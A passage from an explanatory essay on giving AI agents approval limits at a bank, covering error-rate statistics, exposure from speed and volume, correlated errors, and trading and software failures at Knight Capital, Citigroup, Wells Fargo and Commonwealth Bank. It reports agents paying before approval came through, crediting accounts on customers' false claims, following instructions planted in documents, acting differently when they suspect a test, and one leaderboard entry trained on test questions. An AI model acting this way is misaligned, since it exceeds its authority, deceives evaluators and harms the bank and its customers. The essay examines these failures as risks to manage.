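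Another task tests judgment more directly. A customer has sold a truck, and $10,105.91 is left after the bank takes what he owes on it and some interest. He wants to keep part of it for payroll and use the rest to pay down a credit line, but he hasn't said how much payroll needs. In one attempt, Grok asked for the amount and waited for the answer, which was $6,000. In another, it noted that nobody had given a figure, put the whole sum in the customer's operating account and offered to change it later. It did the arithmetic correctly both times. Software that blocks unapproved payments could have stopped the $51,800 transfer, but it can't detect a missing instruction.

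Other tests found similar habits. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of failures on their banking tasks to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed he meant credit cards. In a separate 80-task test, Artificial Analysis found that agents had committed early to a wrong interpretation in 57% of the failures it classified. Sierra describes the opposite fault, in which an agent does what the customer asked and then adds something he didn't ask for, such as a fraud dispute on top of a replacement card.

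An agent's ratings of its own confidence might help a bank choose which cases go to a person. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applicants' bank statements. The best model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. The researchers then had each model rate its confidence in every transaction it listed, from 1 to 5, and discarded those rated below 5. The best score rose to 83.6%, and six of the seven models improved. The seventh, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did worse, so a bank would first have to check that low ratings coincide with mistakes.

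The bank also has to look for mistakes in the decisions that no person has reviewed. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested models on alerts that a customer's name may match one on a sanctions list. It recommends that human reviewers draw their sample from the alerts the model dismissed, because nobody else will look at those. On the refund desk, this means rechecking the claims that the agent paid without asking, since a clerk has already looked at the ones it passed on.

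### False claims and planted instructions

A clerk also has to judge whether a customer is telling the truth. In one of the τ-bench banking tasks, the agent files a dispute and sees that it is under review. The customer then says that all his disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents credited the account without checking. Shi and colleagues attributed about 4% of failures to trusting customers in this way. The total includes failures on tasks in which nobody lied, so the figure doesn't measure how often a lie succeeds.

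Agents may also follow instructions hidden in a document or web page that they read for information. JPMorgan lists this, along with tampered results from other software, among the risks that can emerge after launch, and says that testing beforehand may not be enough. Tests like the life insurer's can reveal only the manipulations that the testers think of.

Benchmarks that test only agents can't show whether fraudsters trick agents more often than clerks. A bank could find out by giving its clerks and its agent the same requests, backed by doctored receipts and false stories, and counting how many each pays. If the clerks pay 5% and the agent pays 3%, the risk of deception is no reason to give the agent a lower limit.

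However, the agent may notice that it is being tested. While developing his benchmark, Rupawalla saw an agent describe an email as "likely planted" and wonder whether the task was a trap. Gemini split a single $204 credit into two because it thought an evaluator wanted to see two deposits. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with a real customer, just as a clerk is more careful when an auditor is watching. Test claims therefore give better evidence when the bank slips them into ordinary work.

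### What a loan officer's discretion adds

Most refunds need little judgment, but loans need more, and the evidence on human judgment in lending is mixed. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig, in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes* (2017), studied an Indian bank that rotated its loan officers, so whether a borrower shared his officer's religion or caste could change for reasons unrelated to his creditworthiness. Borrowers with an officer from their own group got better access to credit and had to pledge less collateral. They also repaid better, even after that officer had left.

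The researchers think the most likely explanation is that a shared background helps an officer find out who will repay. An agent that sees only the file would miss this kind of knowledge, which is rarely recorded there. But the result also means that a borrower's access to credit depended partly on which officer the bank happened to post to his branch. An equally sound borrower from another group would have lost out, even though the officer's loan book would have looked excellent.

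Replacing the officer with an agent doesn't remove this problem. Toles and colleagues inserted deposits from people and companies with different names into bank statements, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and 74.0% of those with names in other languages. Four of the models flagged every deposit whose sender had an Arabic, Hindi or Chinese name in its original script. The names were the only clue, so the models treated a sender's name as evidence of where the money came from. A loan officer with this habit affects the borrowers at one branch, but an agent could apply it to every applicant at the bank.

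In lending, then, accuracy on the documents is only part of competence. A bank can judge the value of its officers' discretion from the records of exceptions and overrides that the OCC tells examiners to look at. If loans that officers approved against the rules have been repaid as well as the others, the officers probably knew something useful. The agent hasn't shown that it would know it too, so the bank has a reason to keep those loans with people.

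### How many clean cases a low error rate takes

A bank can use an agent's track record to calculate an upper bound on its error rate. Suppose the bank rechecks n of the agent's refunds and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

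If an agent handles 300 refunds without an error, its error rate is probably below 1%, which is the clerks' rate. To show a rate below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 refunds without an error. The agent decides that many in two and a half days, but rechecking them at eight minutes each would take one clerk 50 working days.

Requiring a perfect record is a bad test, though. The agent in the earlier example got 0.5% of refunds wrong, half the clerks' rate, but it has only a 22% chance (0.995^300) of getting 300 refunds in a row right. The bank would reject a better approver more than three times out of four. It does better to allow some errors and check more cases. Five errors in 1,000 refunds give an upper bound of about 1.05% on the agent's error rate, just above the clerks' 1%. Ten errors in 2,000 give about 0.85%, which is low enough to show that the agent makes fewer errors than the clerks.

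### Similar cases and rare large ones

The formula assumes that each case is an independent test. Toles and colleagues checked this by preparing two versions of each case, with different documents but the same question and answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got the first version wrong, it was 10.7 times as likely to get the second wrong as when it got the first right. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The researchers concluded that most errors came from consistent mistaken beliefs rather than chance.

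Clean cases are dependent in the same way. If the agent understands the rule for duplicate charges, its fortieth correct refund of one adds almost no evidence to the first few. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group of similar ones, and ρ ranges from 0, if the cases in a group are independent, to 1, if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose the 3,000 refunds fall into 100 types of 30 each. If ρ is only 0.1, they count as about 3,000 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 770 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%. If ρ is 1, they count as 100, and the bound is 3%.

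Competence on large refunds is even harder to demonstrate because there are few of them. Suppose 1% of claims, or 12 a day, are for more than $400. A random sample of 3,000 refunds would contain about 30 of them. Even if all 30 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for large refunds would be about 10%. The bank can't assume that the overall error rate applies to them, because fraudsters have most reason to make large claims.

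The bank could instead recheck every refund above $400. It would collect 300 in 25 working days, enough to show an error rate below 1% if all were right. This wouldn't work for lending, because a branch that makes 50 loans a year would need 60 years to make 3,000, and nobody learns that a loan was a mistake until the borrower stops paying. A bank can add invented loan applications to the test, but these only cover the frauds and oddities that the bank's own staff could imagine.

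Evidence that an agent is competent is weakest near the top of its approval limit. Nearly all of it comes from $20 refunds, because they are so common, but a $500 limit matters mainly for refunds of several hundred dollars. If an agent has a clean record but almost all its refunds were below $200, the bank has good evidence for a $200 limit and little for a $500 one.

### When the bank changes the model

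New instructions or a change made by a supplier can put an agent's measured error rate out of date. JPMorgan Chase warned that software an agent depends on can behave differently after an update. Hsu and colleagues propose that a change to the model should normally void the certificate if it could alter the behaviour that the bank tested. Other changes would require only a partial retest or none.

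An update usually makes a model better on average, but it may also change how the model works. According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 passed more of the banking tests than GPT-5.2 while making 9.1 searches per task instead of 19.4. Bank staff who had judged the agent's thoroughness by its searches would have to relearn what a careful case looks like. Switching suppliers can change even more. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to hold some funds and then arrange a check on the beneficiary. Sol passed it eight times out of eight and Grok never did. On another task, which involved amended instructions, Grok passed six times and Sol never did.

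The bank can test the new version on the 3,000 refunds it has already rechecked, comparing its decisions with the known right answers before any money moves. This is much cheaper than 50 days of a clerk's time, but it works only if the agent's developers keep those cases out of its instructions and examples. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, withdrew one agent's results because its file of examples contained questions from the test. A bank that corrects its agent by showing it past mistakes can easily do the same thing by accident, so it needs some new cases for each test.

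### Whether staff face the same test

Supporters of matching limits can object that no clerk has to get 3,000 refunds right before she receives a $500 limit. This is a good objection to the 0.1% standard, which would require the agent's error rate to be no more than a tenth of the clerks'.

The objection is weaker against the 1% standard, because ordinary supervision comes close to meeting it. A supervisor who rechecks six of a recruit's 60 refunds every day for 60 working days checks 360 in total. If all are correct, the upper bound on the recruit's error rate is 3/360, or 0.83%. Requiring 2,000 rechecked refunds from the agent, with no more than ten errors, is stricter. But the agent is easier to test than a person, because it can process them in two days using old claims, with no customer waiting and no money at risk.

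The bank also knows a good deal about people without testing them. A clerk who handles 360 ordinary claims well will probably notice a receipt dated next year, because she has long experience with receipts. She also knows that requesting approval isn't the same as getting it. The agents in Rupawalla's test could do the arithmetic for a truck sale, but some paid before the approval came through. Good results on ordinary cases are therefore weaker evidence about unusual ones for an agent than for a clerk. The bank has to test agents directly on unusual cases, such as near-identical complaints, missing instructions, and customers who claim an approval that the records don't show. It can mostly infer how a clerk will handle them, with a supervisor nearby as backup.

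## How speed and volume change what a limit allows

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes go wrong, and the approval limit is only one of three quantities that determine how much the bank can lose when it does. The most that a faulty approver can pay out before the bank stops it is

E = L × r × T

where L is the per-case limit, r is the number of cases it decides per day, and T is the number of days until the bank notices the fault and stops it. E is the bank's *exposure*, and it is a worst case. It assumes that every decision during those days is wrong and is for the full amount of the limit.

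Suppose the bank takes two days to stop a fault on the refund desk. One faulty clerk who decides 60 refunds a day with a $500 limit can approve at most $500 × 60 × 2 = $60,000 in that time. An agent with the same limit decides 1,200 a day, so it can approve up to $500 × 1,200 × 2 = $1.2 million. If refunds become so quick that customers request ten times as many, the maximum rises to $12 million with no change to the limit.

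An ordinary fault would cost much less. Refunds average $80, so an agent that approved every claim for two days would pay out $80 × 1,200 × 2 = $192,000, mostly to customers who were owed it. The loss would approach $1.2 million only if somebody exploited the fault, for example by discovering that the agent pays any claim and filing for $500 repeatedly. Those extra claims would also push r above 1,200, so the loss could exceed $1.2 million.

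The clerk's $60,000 depends on her spending eight minutes on each claim. A dishonest clerk who spent ten seconds on each could approve 2,880 refunds in an eight-hour day. The desk receives only 1,200, though, and to approve all of those she would have to take all her colleagues' work, which they would notice.

### The same total, within reach of one fault

Giving the agent a $500 limit doesn't increase the desk's total authority if the workload stays the same. The agent can approve $1.2 million a day, which makes it look twenty times as dangerous as a clerk who can approve $60,000, but it replaced twenty clerks who together could already approve $1.2 million.

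Replacing the twenty clerks with an agent has changed how much of their combined authority can be misused because of one fault. A clerk who misunderstands the policy can misuse 5% of that authority. For the clerks to pay out the full $1.2 million wrongly, all twenty would have to fail during the same two days. With the agent, one misreading could cause the same loss, because the same software decides every case. Dividing the work among many people protected the bank, although nobody had listed it as a control.

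The agent also has no built-in cap on volume. The bank would have to budget for 200 clerks to decide 12,000 refunds a day, and whoever approved that budget could see the desk's authority rising from $600,000 to $6 million a day. With an agent, the exposure rises tenfold without anyone agreeing to it. To bring the exposure back to $1.2 million, the bank would have to cut the limit to $50 or stop faults within a fifth of a working day, about an hour and a half.

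The FSB suggests in a draft that a person approve agents' transactions above a certain value. This has the same gap, because it sets L but not r or T. A bank could require approval for every refund above $500 and still have an exposure of $12 million.

### Splitting one payment into many

A per-case limit works only if each payment counts as one case. In principle, an approver can send a single customer the whole of E by splitting payments.

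Splitting a large payment is harder for a clerk to do and to hide than it is for an agent. To pay an accomplice $30,000 in pieces of $500, a clerk would spend the whole day on 60 refunds to the same person, and a supervisor who rechecked any six of them would see the pattern. The agent could make the same 60 payments in 24 minutes, and they would be only 5% of its 1,200 decisions that day. A random sample of six decisions would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^6).

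People also split transactions for innocent reasons. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes a case at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from a competitor to Citigroup, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it was above the €20 million limit on a single order. Citigroup's staff split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares and resubmitted them.

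Only the larger order arrived before the closing auction ended. The exchange had also rejected the matching sale, and staff didn't see that alert until the auction was over. Citigroup therefore bought two million shares with no price limit and nothing to offset them. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In its internal review, the firm concluded that its software should have been able to split trades so that exchanges wouldn't reject them.

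Dividing a large order is normal in share trading, and the loss came from the missing sale. But the staff treated the limit as a rule about the size of each order, which they could satisfy without reducing the total. A refund agent might do the same. If it is told to settle a claim and the payment system rejects $2,000, four payments of $500 are an obvious way to finish the job, and it could choose them without intending to evade a control. In Rupawalla's tests, an agent split one credit into two without being asked, though for a much odder reason.

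An approver can also split a payment across systems. Stephen T (2026), a fraud specialist who responded independently to the FSB's consultation, pointed out that a limit on one payment channel does little if another channel has none. If the agent can refund a card charge and also credit the customer's account as a goodwill gesture, a $500 limit on each allows $1,000. Customers can also split a claim by filing several small ones from different accounts. To catch this, the bank has to add up related payments, which a per-case limit doesn't do.

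### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened.

Knight used a program to break customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program had an old feature that kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left its code in place, and in 2005 it moved the counter without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. When customers' orders for a new trading scheme reached that server, they activated the old feature, which kept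 sending orders because the counter no longer worked.

The faulty code processed 212 customer orders and produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second. The trades averaged roughly 99 shares each, so a tighter limit on trade size would hardly have helped.

The number of customer requests hardly mattered either, because Knight's program turned 212 of them into 4 million actions. For a refund agent, r should therefore count outgoing payments, since a fault could make the agent credit the same claim repeatedly. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. A refund desk could compare credits with claims in the same way.

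Knight did cap the total in the account that collected the unexplained trades at $2 million, but it hadn't connected the cap to anything that would stop orders. It also had no firm-wide cap that would block orders automatically. Staff watched a screen that showed positions without their limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from, and the program kept trading while they looked for the cause. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old feature on those servers too.

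Knight built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or $148 million a minute. At that pace, it would have reached the $2 million cap in about a second. A working stop at the cap would have limited the loss to roughly $140,000, assuming losses grew in proportion to positions. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

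Knight's program was ordinary software with a broken counter, so the case doesn't show how often AI agents go wrong. An agent that could read its own records might have noticed that it was filling the same order thousands of times, or it might have carried on. Knight's program also didn't have to wait for a customer before each order, as a refund desk usually does before each refund. The case is extreme, because regulators don't publish orders about brokers whose limits stopped a fault immediately. Still, any software that can act repeatedly without a working stop could fail this way, including an AI agent that moves money.

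### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a human trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. That created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the number of units by a default price of −1. The trader checked the value, saw −58,000,000, and took it for the expected figure.

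Citigroup had hard limits, which a trader couldn't override, on the size of each order. They blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. The remaining 291 orders were all within the limits, at an average of about $670 million each, but together they were worth $196 billion. The firm's New York desk had had a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, but its London desk had none. Both regulators called a hard basket limit the primary control against this kind of error. A softer limit of $100 million on the basket did produce a warning, but the trader could override it, and the warning didn't show the basket's value because prices were missing.

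The trader received 711 warnings in a single window that displayed 18 at a time, and dismissed all that could be dismissed. A few more orders failed because of missing data and closed markets, and the rest, worth $189 billion, went to a trading program. During trading, automatic controls suspended 242 of those orders, worth $163 billion. The trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes after entering them, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million.

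Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion before the cancellation, partly because its trading program was designed to release each order in small slices over the rest of the day. Splitting the orders reduced the loss in this case because the selling was slow. Knight's program also sent small orders, but as fast as it could.

Afterwards Citigroup cut its limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million and capped the London desk's baskets at $4 billion. The new cap would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but it is almost seventy times the $58 million that the trader intended to trade. A basket entered as $580 million by mistake would still be under the cap. A total limit prevents only errors that exceed it, so the protection depends on how low the bank sets it.

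The trader was an accountable employee, and one confirmation still released 291 orders, so the case doesn't show that people can be trusted with more authority than agents. Staff limits had already stopped relying on human speed wherever an employee could set off many transactions at once. An agent could have read all 711 warnings in moments, but whether it would then have cancelled the basket depends on its judgment, which nobody tested here.

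### Whether faster detection makes up for faster work

Supporters of equal limits can reply that speed also helps the bank. Software can check every refund as the agent makes it, and the bank can switch the agent off in the middle of a case. A clerk's mistakes may go unnoticed until a supervisor next samples her work. If the bank catches and stops an agent's mistakes much sooner than a clerk's, its exposure from the agent may be no larger.

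The table shows how far this goes, assuming an eight-hour day and cases that arrive evenly.

| Time until the bank stops the agent | Exposure at 1,200 refunds a day | Exposure at 12,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| One day | $600,000 | $6 million |
| One hour | $75,000 | $750,000 |
| Ten minutes | $12,500 | $125,000 |

A bank that stops an agent after 48 minutes has the same $60,000 exposure as one that stops a clerk after two days. If the agent's volume were ten times higher, the bank would have to stop it in less than five minutes to keep its exposure to $60,000.

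Speed doesn't affect exposure if a fault becomes visible after a fixed number of cases, n, however long they take. Then T = n ÷ r, and E = L × r × (n ÷ r) = L × n. If it takes 120 cases to reveal a fault, the clerk processes them in two days and the agent in 48 minutes, but both have an exposure of $500 × 120 = $60,000. Automatic checks can work like this, for example by comparing every refund with the original transaction.

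People can't check decisions as fast as an agent makes them. Rechecking 120 refunds at eight minutes each takes one person two days, and the agent decides another 2,400 cases in that time. The exposure is back to $1.2 million unless the bank hires more checkers or makes the agent wait for them. The FSB warned in its draft that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions becomes impractical as banks use more agents. At Citigroup, one monitoring team failed to escalate 284 alerts about the trader's orders, and another sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

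Losses also depend on how easy the fault is to detect. If the agent starts paying $500 on every claim, its hourly total rises from $12,000 to $75,000, and a simple alarm would go off quickly. If it starts wrongly paying 3% of claims instead of 1%, it pays out an extra $1,920 a day, or 2% of the desk's usual total, which ordinary variation could hide. This daily loss is far below the worst case, but over 60 working days it comes to about $115,000.

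T includes the time it takes to stop the agent after someone finds a fault. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong long before they could stop it, and the SEC found that they had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Citigroup's trader spotted the problem at 09:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded just after 09:10. Stephen T recommends that banks set a target time for shutting an agent off and rehearse it as they rehearse other emergencies. The shutdown has to cover every login, open session and sub-agent, because an agent can keep acting through any access that still works. The same response cites a 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. About 34% of them named shutdown procedures for AI models as the AI risk for which their bank was least prepared. A bank therefore needs to time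 a shutdown before it can use ten minutes for T.

For loans, watching more closely or acting faster hardly shortens T, because mistakes stay hidden until borrowers stop paying. A bank that could switch an agent off within seconds would have no reason to do so before then. Suppose borrowers first miss payments after six months, or 125 working days. A branch head with KGB's lowest limit of 10 lakh rupees who approves one loan a day has an exposure of 10 × 1 × 125 = 1,250 lakh. An agent with the same limit that approves ten loans a day has an exposure of 12,500 lakh, 25 times the largest loan that KGB's chairman's committee can approve.

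## When the same error is repeated across many cases

The exposure formula, E = L × r × T, describes the worst case, in which every decision is wrong until someone stops the agent. On an ordinary day only a few decisions are wrong, and the bank's risk then depends on whether those errors are *correlated*, meaning that they tend to occur together because they share a cause. A clerk who misremembers the rule on duplicate charges may get several cases wrong in a week, but other clerks still get theirs right. An agent that decides every case can repeat the same misreading in all the cases the rule covers.

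### Equal error rates, unequal risk

Suppose an approver decides n cases, each has a probability p of being wrong, and the bank loses L on each wrong one. The expected total loss is L × n × p. The *variance*, which measures how far the total tends to stray from that average, is

Var = L² n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two cases, and it runs from 0 to 1, as in the count of similar refunds. Each case contributes L²p(1 − p) to the variance. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cases, and each adds ρ times that amount, which gives the term in square brackets.

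If each refund has a probability p of being wrong, and the correlation between errors in any two refunds is ρ, then once one refund is known to be wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from p to p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.5% and ρ = 0.05, that chance is about 5.5%.

The refund desk decides 1,200 cases a day. Assume that the clerks and the agent both get 0.5% of them wrong, and that each wrong refund costs the full $500. The expected loss is $500 × 1,200 × 0.5% = $3,000 a day, whether the clerks or the agent decide the cases. The *standard deviation*, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size in dollars of the daily swings around that average.

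| Who decides the 1,200 cases | Expected loss per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose errors are all independent | $3,000 | about $1,200 |
| Twenty clerks, with ρ = 0.05 among each clerk's own 60 cases | $3,000 | about $2,400 |
| One agent, with ρ = 0.05 among all 1,200 cases | $3,000 | about $9,500 |

The clerks and the agent have the same error rate and the same ρ, but the agent's daily loss varies about four times as much. The agent could produce this variation by making no errors for ten days and then getting 5.5% of refunds wrong on the eleventh, which is about 66 refunds, costing $33,000. A manager who checked on a random day would probably conclude that the agent made no mistakes.

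A large bank can absorb $33,000, and a bank that cared only about its average loss would have no reason to prefer the clerks. Losses on loans can be much larger. Suppose 50 branch heads each approve 50 loans a year of 10 lakh rupees, and the bank loses everything on 2% of them. The expected loss is 500 lakh a year. If the losses on each head's loans are correlated only with each other, at ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation is about 130 lakh. If one agent approves all 2,500 loans with the same ρ, the standard deviation is about 790 lakh, which is more than the chairman's committee at KGB may approve in a single decision.

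Handling more cases doesn't reduce this risk relative to the expected loss. If the desk's volume rose to 12,000 refunds a day and the errors were independent, the standard deviation would fall to about 13% of the expected loss. For the agent, it would remain more than three times the expected loss, because the same cause of error would affect the new cases too.

Clerks can also repeat one another's errors, because they share a manual, a training course and a supervisor. A badly worded policy memo can mislead all twenty. If the errors of different clerks have a correlation of only 0.01, the desk's standard deviation doubles to about $4,800. The agent's is still about twice that, but the gap is much smaller than the table suggests.

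### Estimating the correlation

The 0.05 is illustrative. A bank can estimate its own figure by rechecking refunds on many days and seeing whether the errors tend to fall on the same days. Suppose it rechecks 60 a day for 50 days and finds 15 errors. Independent errors would fall on about 13 days. If the agent were prone to errors on only one day in eleven, they would fall on four or five days, about three at a time.

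To estimate ρ, the correlation between errors, the bank divides the variance of the daily error count by mp(1 − p), the variance expected if errors were independent, where m is the 60 refunds rechecked each day and p is the error rate. If the ratio is D, then ρ = (D − 1) ÷ (m − 1). A ratio of 3.95 gives 2.95 ÷ 59 = 0.05. The bank should repeat the calculation with refunds grouped by type of claim, because a misread rule may affect the same type every day.

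Fifteen errors give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A larger problem is that the sample can't show a weakness no customer has run into yet. An agent with such a weakness will appear to have almost no correlation between its errors, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Copies of one agent share the same model and instructions, so their mistakes should be similar. Rupawalla's banking tasks give some idea of how similar. GPT-6.1 Sol, working with a simulated manager, passed 42.5% of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of passing, Sol would have failed all eight attempts on about 1% of tasks. It did so on 11 of the 25 (44%). Some of those tasks were probably hard, and people's failures would also cluster on hard tasks, but a second copy of Sol would have been little use as a backup on any of the 11.

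Making the model's output more random doesn't seem to help much. Wu and colleagues (2024, summarised in Kim, Garg and colleagues' 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*) found that the code one model writes varies less than the code in its training data, and that changing the prompt or the randomness settings didn't fix this.

A bank could instead use models from different companies, but these may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models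 from different companies.

If that pattern holds for refund agents, a better model will make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes will be more alike. Suppose an upgrade halves the agent's error rate to 0.25% and doubles ρ to 0.1. The expected loss falls to $1,500 a day, but the standard deviation stays at about $9,500.

Exam questions have definite answers, though, and a flawed test can mark correct answers as mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 chose the same answer on one of these questions, and 36 chose the same answer on six others. Flaws in the test explain some of this agreement.

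The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it also isn't a value of ρ. A refund desk needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same claim. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines these two rates. It takes five answers from each model to each question and pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer.

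One of the banks Chabria described was considering using software as the checker. A bank that does so could apply this measure to the agent and its checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. If the checker misreads the refund policy in the same way as the agent, the bank has two approvals on record but little extra protection.

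Economists have studied a related problem, *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. Independent employers make different mistakes, so one may hire a good candidate whom another overlooked. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), however, put a bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market with shared advice and concluded that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there, though it did not settle whether the same is true in other models.

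In a hiring market, a candidate whom one firm rejects can still work for another, which offsets some of the harm. A bank has less protection on a refund desk, because it bears every wrong payment and the losses add up.

### Wells Fargo's fee calculation

Software at Wells Fargo repeated one mistake for years. The bank used a tool to decide whether borrowers who were behind on their mortgages qualified for a loan modification, a change in terms that makes a loan easier to keep up with. The tool overstated attorneys' fees, and some borrowers who should have qualified didn't. *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022), a federal court order in a lawsuit by borrowers, describes their allegation that the tool added the maximum fees allowed by a government programme to the fees actually incurred, when it should have capped the fees at that maximum. The bank never charged borrowers the inflated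 fees, as HousingWire reported in *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*, so the mistake didn't appear on their bills.

The error lasted from at least 2011 until April 2018, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022). Wells Fargo noticed it in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it hadn't stopped anyone from getting a modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway, and discovered in March 2018 that the correction hadn't worked. It agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

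The bank also had trouble identifying the customers it had harmed. In August 2018 it disclosed that it had wrongly refused about 625 customers. By November the count was 870, of whom about 545 had lost their homes (Fortune, 2018). In 2020 the court approved a settlement for 505 borrowers who had lost their homes, and shortly afterwards the bank identified 741 more. The Bureau's order refers to about 3,200 mortgage accounts with various kinds of wrong outcomes, and $77.2 million in compensation.

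### Commonwealth Bank's missing code

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced cash machines that counted deposits and credited them at once. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. The bank's software found the deposits it had to report by searching for two transaction codes. According to the bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), which includes a statement of facts agreed with the agency, the bank introduced a third code for some cash deposits in November 2012 to get rid of an error message that customers were seeing online, but nobody added that code to the search.

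For almost three years, the software did not report any deposits with the new code. The bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering A$624.7 million and about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the machines, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018). The court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million for this and its other breaches of the anti-money-laundering law.

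The bank learned of the fault in August 2015, when AUSTRAC asked about two missing reports. It then filed the entire backlog within about six weeks.

### How far the two cases apply to agents

At both banks, one program handled every case of its kind, so no colleague was handling similar cases differently, and no single result looked strange. The same would be true of an agent that takes over the refund desk. An approval limit would not have helped at either bank, because it applies only to what an approver approves. Wells Fargo's tool wrongly refused help, and Commonwealth Bank's search left out reports. Similarly, a $100 limit would be no better than a $500 limit at stopping a refund agent from refusing valid claims.

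But both programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so every deposit with the third code went unreported. An AI agent that misreads a rule might apply it wrongly to 60% of the relevant claims and correctly to the rest, depending on how the customer worded the request. Its errors would still share a cause, but the correctly handled claims could make them look like ordinary carelessness. An agent is also more flexible than a fixed search and might have asked why a deposit of A$15,000 had no report attached, but nobody tested that, so the possibility deserves little weight.

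An agent's behaviour can also change even if the bank changes nothing. The FSB warned in its draft that suppliers may replace the models behind their systems without adequate notice, and that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, had introduced the new code itself, and the staff who investigated could find out when.

People can share a mistaken rule too. Commonwealth Bank's monitoring team wrongly believed that the law on reporting suspicious customers didn't require another report on similar activity within three months. On 40 occasions it filed late or not at all. Supporters of agents could cite this case against the claim that staff make only scattered errors.

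### Whether a uniform error is easier to correct

Supporters of equal limits have a good reply to the variance formula. If twenty clerks each make a different kind of mistake, a supervisor has to find each one and retrain each person. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, the bank has to find it only once, and can then search for every affected case and correct them all at the same time.

A supervisor who rechecks a sample of refunds is more likely to catch errors when they are concentrated on one day. On the agent's bad day, when 5.5% of refunds are wrong, rechecking 60 of them gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the desk makes the same number of mistakes in the long run but spreads them evenly, so that 0.5% of refunds are wrong each day, the chance is 26%.

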